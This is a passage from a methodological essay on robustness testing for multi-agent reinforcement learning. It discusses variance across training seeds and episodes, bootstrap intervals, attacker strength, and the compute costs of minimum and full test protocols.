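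Losses can also fall unequally across agents. Suppose three robots normally deliver 7, 7 and 6 parcels. After one disturbance they deliver 5 each, and after another they deliver 7, 7 and 1. The team total is 15 both times, but in the second case one robot's customers get almost nothing. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) calculates a separate worst case for each agent, in which the other agents act together to do it as much harm as possible while following only policies that would be optimal for their own tasks. To measure unequal losses in a team with a shared reward, the environment would have to record something for each agent, such as deliveries or waiting time.

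### One number for everything

In *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combine several measures, such as reward and the number of collisions, into one robustness score. They start with how much each measure fluctuates when the environment changes. To remove the units, they use a conditional version of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

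Experts set one group of weights in advance. Aiming second group comes from α-Rank, a method that ranks strategies by simulating a population in which successful strategies gradually replace weaker ones. Here the measures are the strategies, in a game that models how consistently they rank the policies, and each measure's long-run share of the population becomes its weight. The scoring method then blends the two groups of weights. The researchers tried it with several common algorithms in competitive and cooperative tasks they built in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator. They report that the score measured stability effectively in both kinds of task.

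The study is right to look beyond average reward, but stable performance isn't necessarily good performance. By the ordinary coefficient of variation, a team that delivers two parcels under every condition gets a perfect score of 0, while a team that delivers 20 under half the conditions and 16 under the rest gets a worse score of 0.11. The measure can also mislead when events are rare, since collision rates of 0.01 and 0.03 per episode give the same coefficient as rates of 10 and 30.

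Weighting by consistency also risks discounting a measure because it shows a problem the others don't. For example, if a disturbance causes collisions but leaves everything else unchanged, the collision count will rank the teams differently from the other measures and may get a low weight. The experts' weights can correct this, but the result then depends on the experts' judgment.

A weighted average hides the choice of how much safety should count against performance. Suppose team A scores 90 for performance and 50 for safety, and team B scores 70 for both. With a weight of 0.4 on safety, A wins by 74 to 70. With a weight of 0.6, B wins by 70 to 66. A platform should publish the separate scores and require a minimum safety score, however well a team performs. It can still offer a combined score if it also publishes the weights.

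### Teams, episodes and chance

Results vary because training is random and because episodes are random. If a laboratory trains $K$ teams with different seeds and tests each in $M$ episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{K M}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ measures how much the teams truly differ and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ how much one team's results vary between episodes. More episodes reduce only the second term.

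MARLSafe's tests had 32 episodes each. With that few episodes, a win rate of 65.62% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 80%. Even 0 wins in 32 episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate as high as about 9%. These ranges apply only to the particular teams tested, and a MAPPO team trained with a different seed might do better or worse.

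Suppose that true win rates vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the average is about 66%. Testing five teams, each trained from a different seed, for 32 episodes each gives a standard error of 5.8 points. Raising the number of episodes to 1,000 per team lowers it to 4.5. Testing ten teams for 32 episodes each lowers it to 4.1, with 320 episodes in total instead of 5,000. Training another team usually takes far more compute than running another episode, but extra episodes cannot reduce the error that comes from variation between seeds.

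"Three seeds" can therefore mean three seeds for the test episodes or three separately trained agents. RoAd-RL uses its three seeds for the test episodes and trains only one agent for each algorithm and task. Its 115,200 episodes give precise results for six agents but little evidence about the algorithms that trained them. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) averages 32 StarCraft episodes per evaluation and shows the standard error over five seeds. With five seeds, a band of one standard error on each side contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, even if the results are normally distributed. A 95% interval needs 2.8 standard errors on each side.

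Starting each disturbed episode from the same random seed as an undisturbed one reduces the number of episodes needed, because easy and difficult starting positions largely cancel out. RobustRLlib uses 20 paired episodes per condition. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is less than half what it would be without pairing. The benefit shrinks when a disturbance quickly makes the two episodes diverge.

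### Averages and intervals

The standard advice on small numbers of runs comes from single-agent research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results. They found that reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100 runs, while published papers usually had three to ten.

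"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which varies less than the median. The measure is suitable for comparing training seeds, but it's wrong for comparing victims or attacks because it drops the lowest quarter of the results.

To show the uncertainty in a score, they recommend bootstrap intervals. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and calculates its score. The middle 95% of thousands of such scores form the interval. If there are several tasks, the computer samples each task's runs separately. In the Atari data, the intervals worked well with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also makes the bootstrap its default, but advises checking whether the data allow an interval from Student's t-distribution, which needs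 fewer runs.

A robustness test should change this procedure so that the bootstrap draws whole teams and keeps each team's results together. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, every trained team goes through all 27 evaluations. Five teams tested under 13 disturbances produce 65 results, but there are still only five independent teams. If the bootstrap draws the 65 results separately, it will make the interval too narrow.

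Running many tests also produces false discoveries. If two equally good algorithms go through 13 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 49% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here means using 99.6% confidence intervals. With thousands of comparisons, this becomes so strict that it misses real differences. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among all reported ones.

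Agarwal and colleagues prefer reporting the size of each difference with its confidence interval to using significance tests. They also ask researchers to publish the results of every run. A robustness platform should go further and store every episode, so anyone can calculate a different score without repeating the tests.

### How hard the attacker tried

A high score under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. On the moon-landing task, the DQN agent scored 0.848 under RoAd-RL's ten-step attack and 0.793 under its one-step attack, although more steps should normally make an attack stronger. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was enough to change the agent's decisions. The step size may also have contributed. Each of the ten steps uses a tenth of the budget, so the attack reaches the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction.

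Learned attackers depend even more on their settings. Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers of one type against each of six defences, and found that the strongest 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% for another. Their main experiments used 2,328 attackers of three types per agent, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200.

Using several types of attacker also mattered. One agent trained to control the two-legged walker scored 5,781 without an attacker. The best of 600 attackers of one type reduced its score only to 4,701, but the best of 432 attackers of another type reduced it to 1,624.

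The report on a test should therefore include:

- the number of training steps and computing hours for each attacker;
- the settings the tester tried, including the unsuccessful ones;
- a curve of the team's return as the attacker trained. If it was still falling at the end, a longer attack would probably have done more damage.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides part of this by separately varying the number of iterations for each of the three parts of its attack. The tester should also train at least one attacker against the team under test, as in the KataGo experiments.

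A platform should always report the undisturbed score next to the disturbed one. On the one-legged hopper, the new training method by Andam and colleagues had the highest worst-case return, 1,569, compared with 1,129 for the runner-up. Without an attack, its return was 2,600 and the runner-up's was 3,555. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably choose the runner-up.

### The bill, and how to reduce it

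In the earlier example, testing a ten-agent team with up to three victims requires 6,300 conditions. Comparing three algorithms on six such tasks, with five training seeds each, means testing 90 teams under a total of 567,000 conditions. At 740 episodes per condition, that is about 420 million episodes. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second would finish in five days, but a single machine that takes ten seconds per episode would need 133 years.

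Strong attackers add to the computing time. Andam and colleagues spent about 8,292 processor hours per environment testing six methods, or 1,382 hours per method. Repeating that for each of 175 victim sets would take about 242,000 hours for one method on one task. The whole study by Li and colleagues took 230,000 hours, though on graphics cards.

| Saving | Effect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
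| Screening with cheap attacks | Learned attackers are necessary only for the worst victim sets | Sets that only a learned attacker can exploit |
| Grouping interchangeable agents | 25 victim sets become eight types on `2s3z` | Differences due to position or history |
| Sampling victim sets | 29 sets instead of 175 | A single disastrous set |
| Adding the worst victim one at a time | 27 sets instead of 175 | Agents that back each other up |
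| A faster simulator | The same tests in less time | Failures that depend on details of the original simulator |

Screening is safe for rejecting teams, because a team that fails an attack that takes little compute is already shown to be fragile. Andam and colleagues screened this way when choosing the settings for each training method, discarding fragile agents after testing them against 20 randomly chosen attackers. Screening is riskier for ruling out victims, because a set of victims that survives random noise may still be vulnerable to a learned attack. A tester can check for this by training attackers for a few random sets as well as for the sets that did worst in screening.

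Sampling 29 sets gives a 95% chance of including a disastrous one if at least one set in ten is disastrous. If only one of the 175 sets is disastrous, the tester needs to sample 167 for the same chance.

Adding victims one at a time means finding the worst single agent, then the worst partner for it, then the worst third agent. This takes $10 + 9 + 8 = 27$ tests, but it would probably miss the two robots that can each clear a blocked aisle. Testing all 45 pairs would find them.

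Andam and colleagues also tried testing fewer attacker settings. For one type of attack, they compared the full grid of 432 settings with random samples of 7 to 56. The larger samples came closer to the strongest attack in the grid, but none produced a stronger one.

Faster simulation is the only saving in the table that leaves the number of tests unchanged. *JaxMARL* (2023) reports significant speed-ups over ordinary CPU-based code, but it has trouble handling a changing number of agents efficiently, a drawback for tests where agents drop out or join. Most of its environments are also rewrites or imitations of older ones, so a laboratory should repeat the most damaging tests in the original simulator.

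### A minimum test and a full test

The following proposal has two versions, both for one task with ten agents. Each version disturbs observations, actions and timing. It starts with 100 episodes per condition, then repeats the most damaging conditions with 740 new episodes each.

| | Minimum test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained teams per algorithm | 5 | 10 |
| Victim sets | Each agent alone, then all together (11) | All sets of up to three, then all together (176) |
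| Cheap attacks | Random | Random and greedy |
| Budgets | 2 | 4 |
| Screening conditions per team | 67, including one undisturbed | 4,224 |
| Learned attackers per team | 2 | 600 |
| Conditions with 740 new episodes | 6 | 61 |
| Recovery tests, 740 episodes each | 3 | 60 |
| Total episodes | 66,800 | About 5.7 million |
| Time at ten seconds per episode | 8 days | 1.8 years |
| Time at 1,000 episodes per second | About a minute | 1.6 hours |

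The minimum test uses two learned attackers, one that falsifies observations and one that overrides actions, each on the victim set that did worst in screening. The full test trains attackers for the ten worst sets and ten random ones, with ten settings for each set and entry point. It should also include lost messages and unfamiliar partners where the task allows them, which would add to the totals. The times exclude training the teams and attackers, which could easily take longer than the tests.

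A laboratory could run the minimum test before publishing a new algorithm, and the platform's organisers could reserve the full test for teams that do well on it. The minimum test can reveal that a team is fragile, but it never disturbs just two agents at once, so a team that depends on a pair of backup robots could pass.
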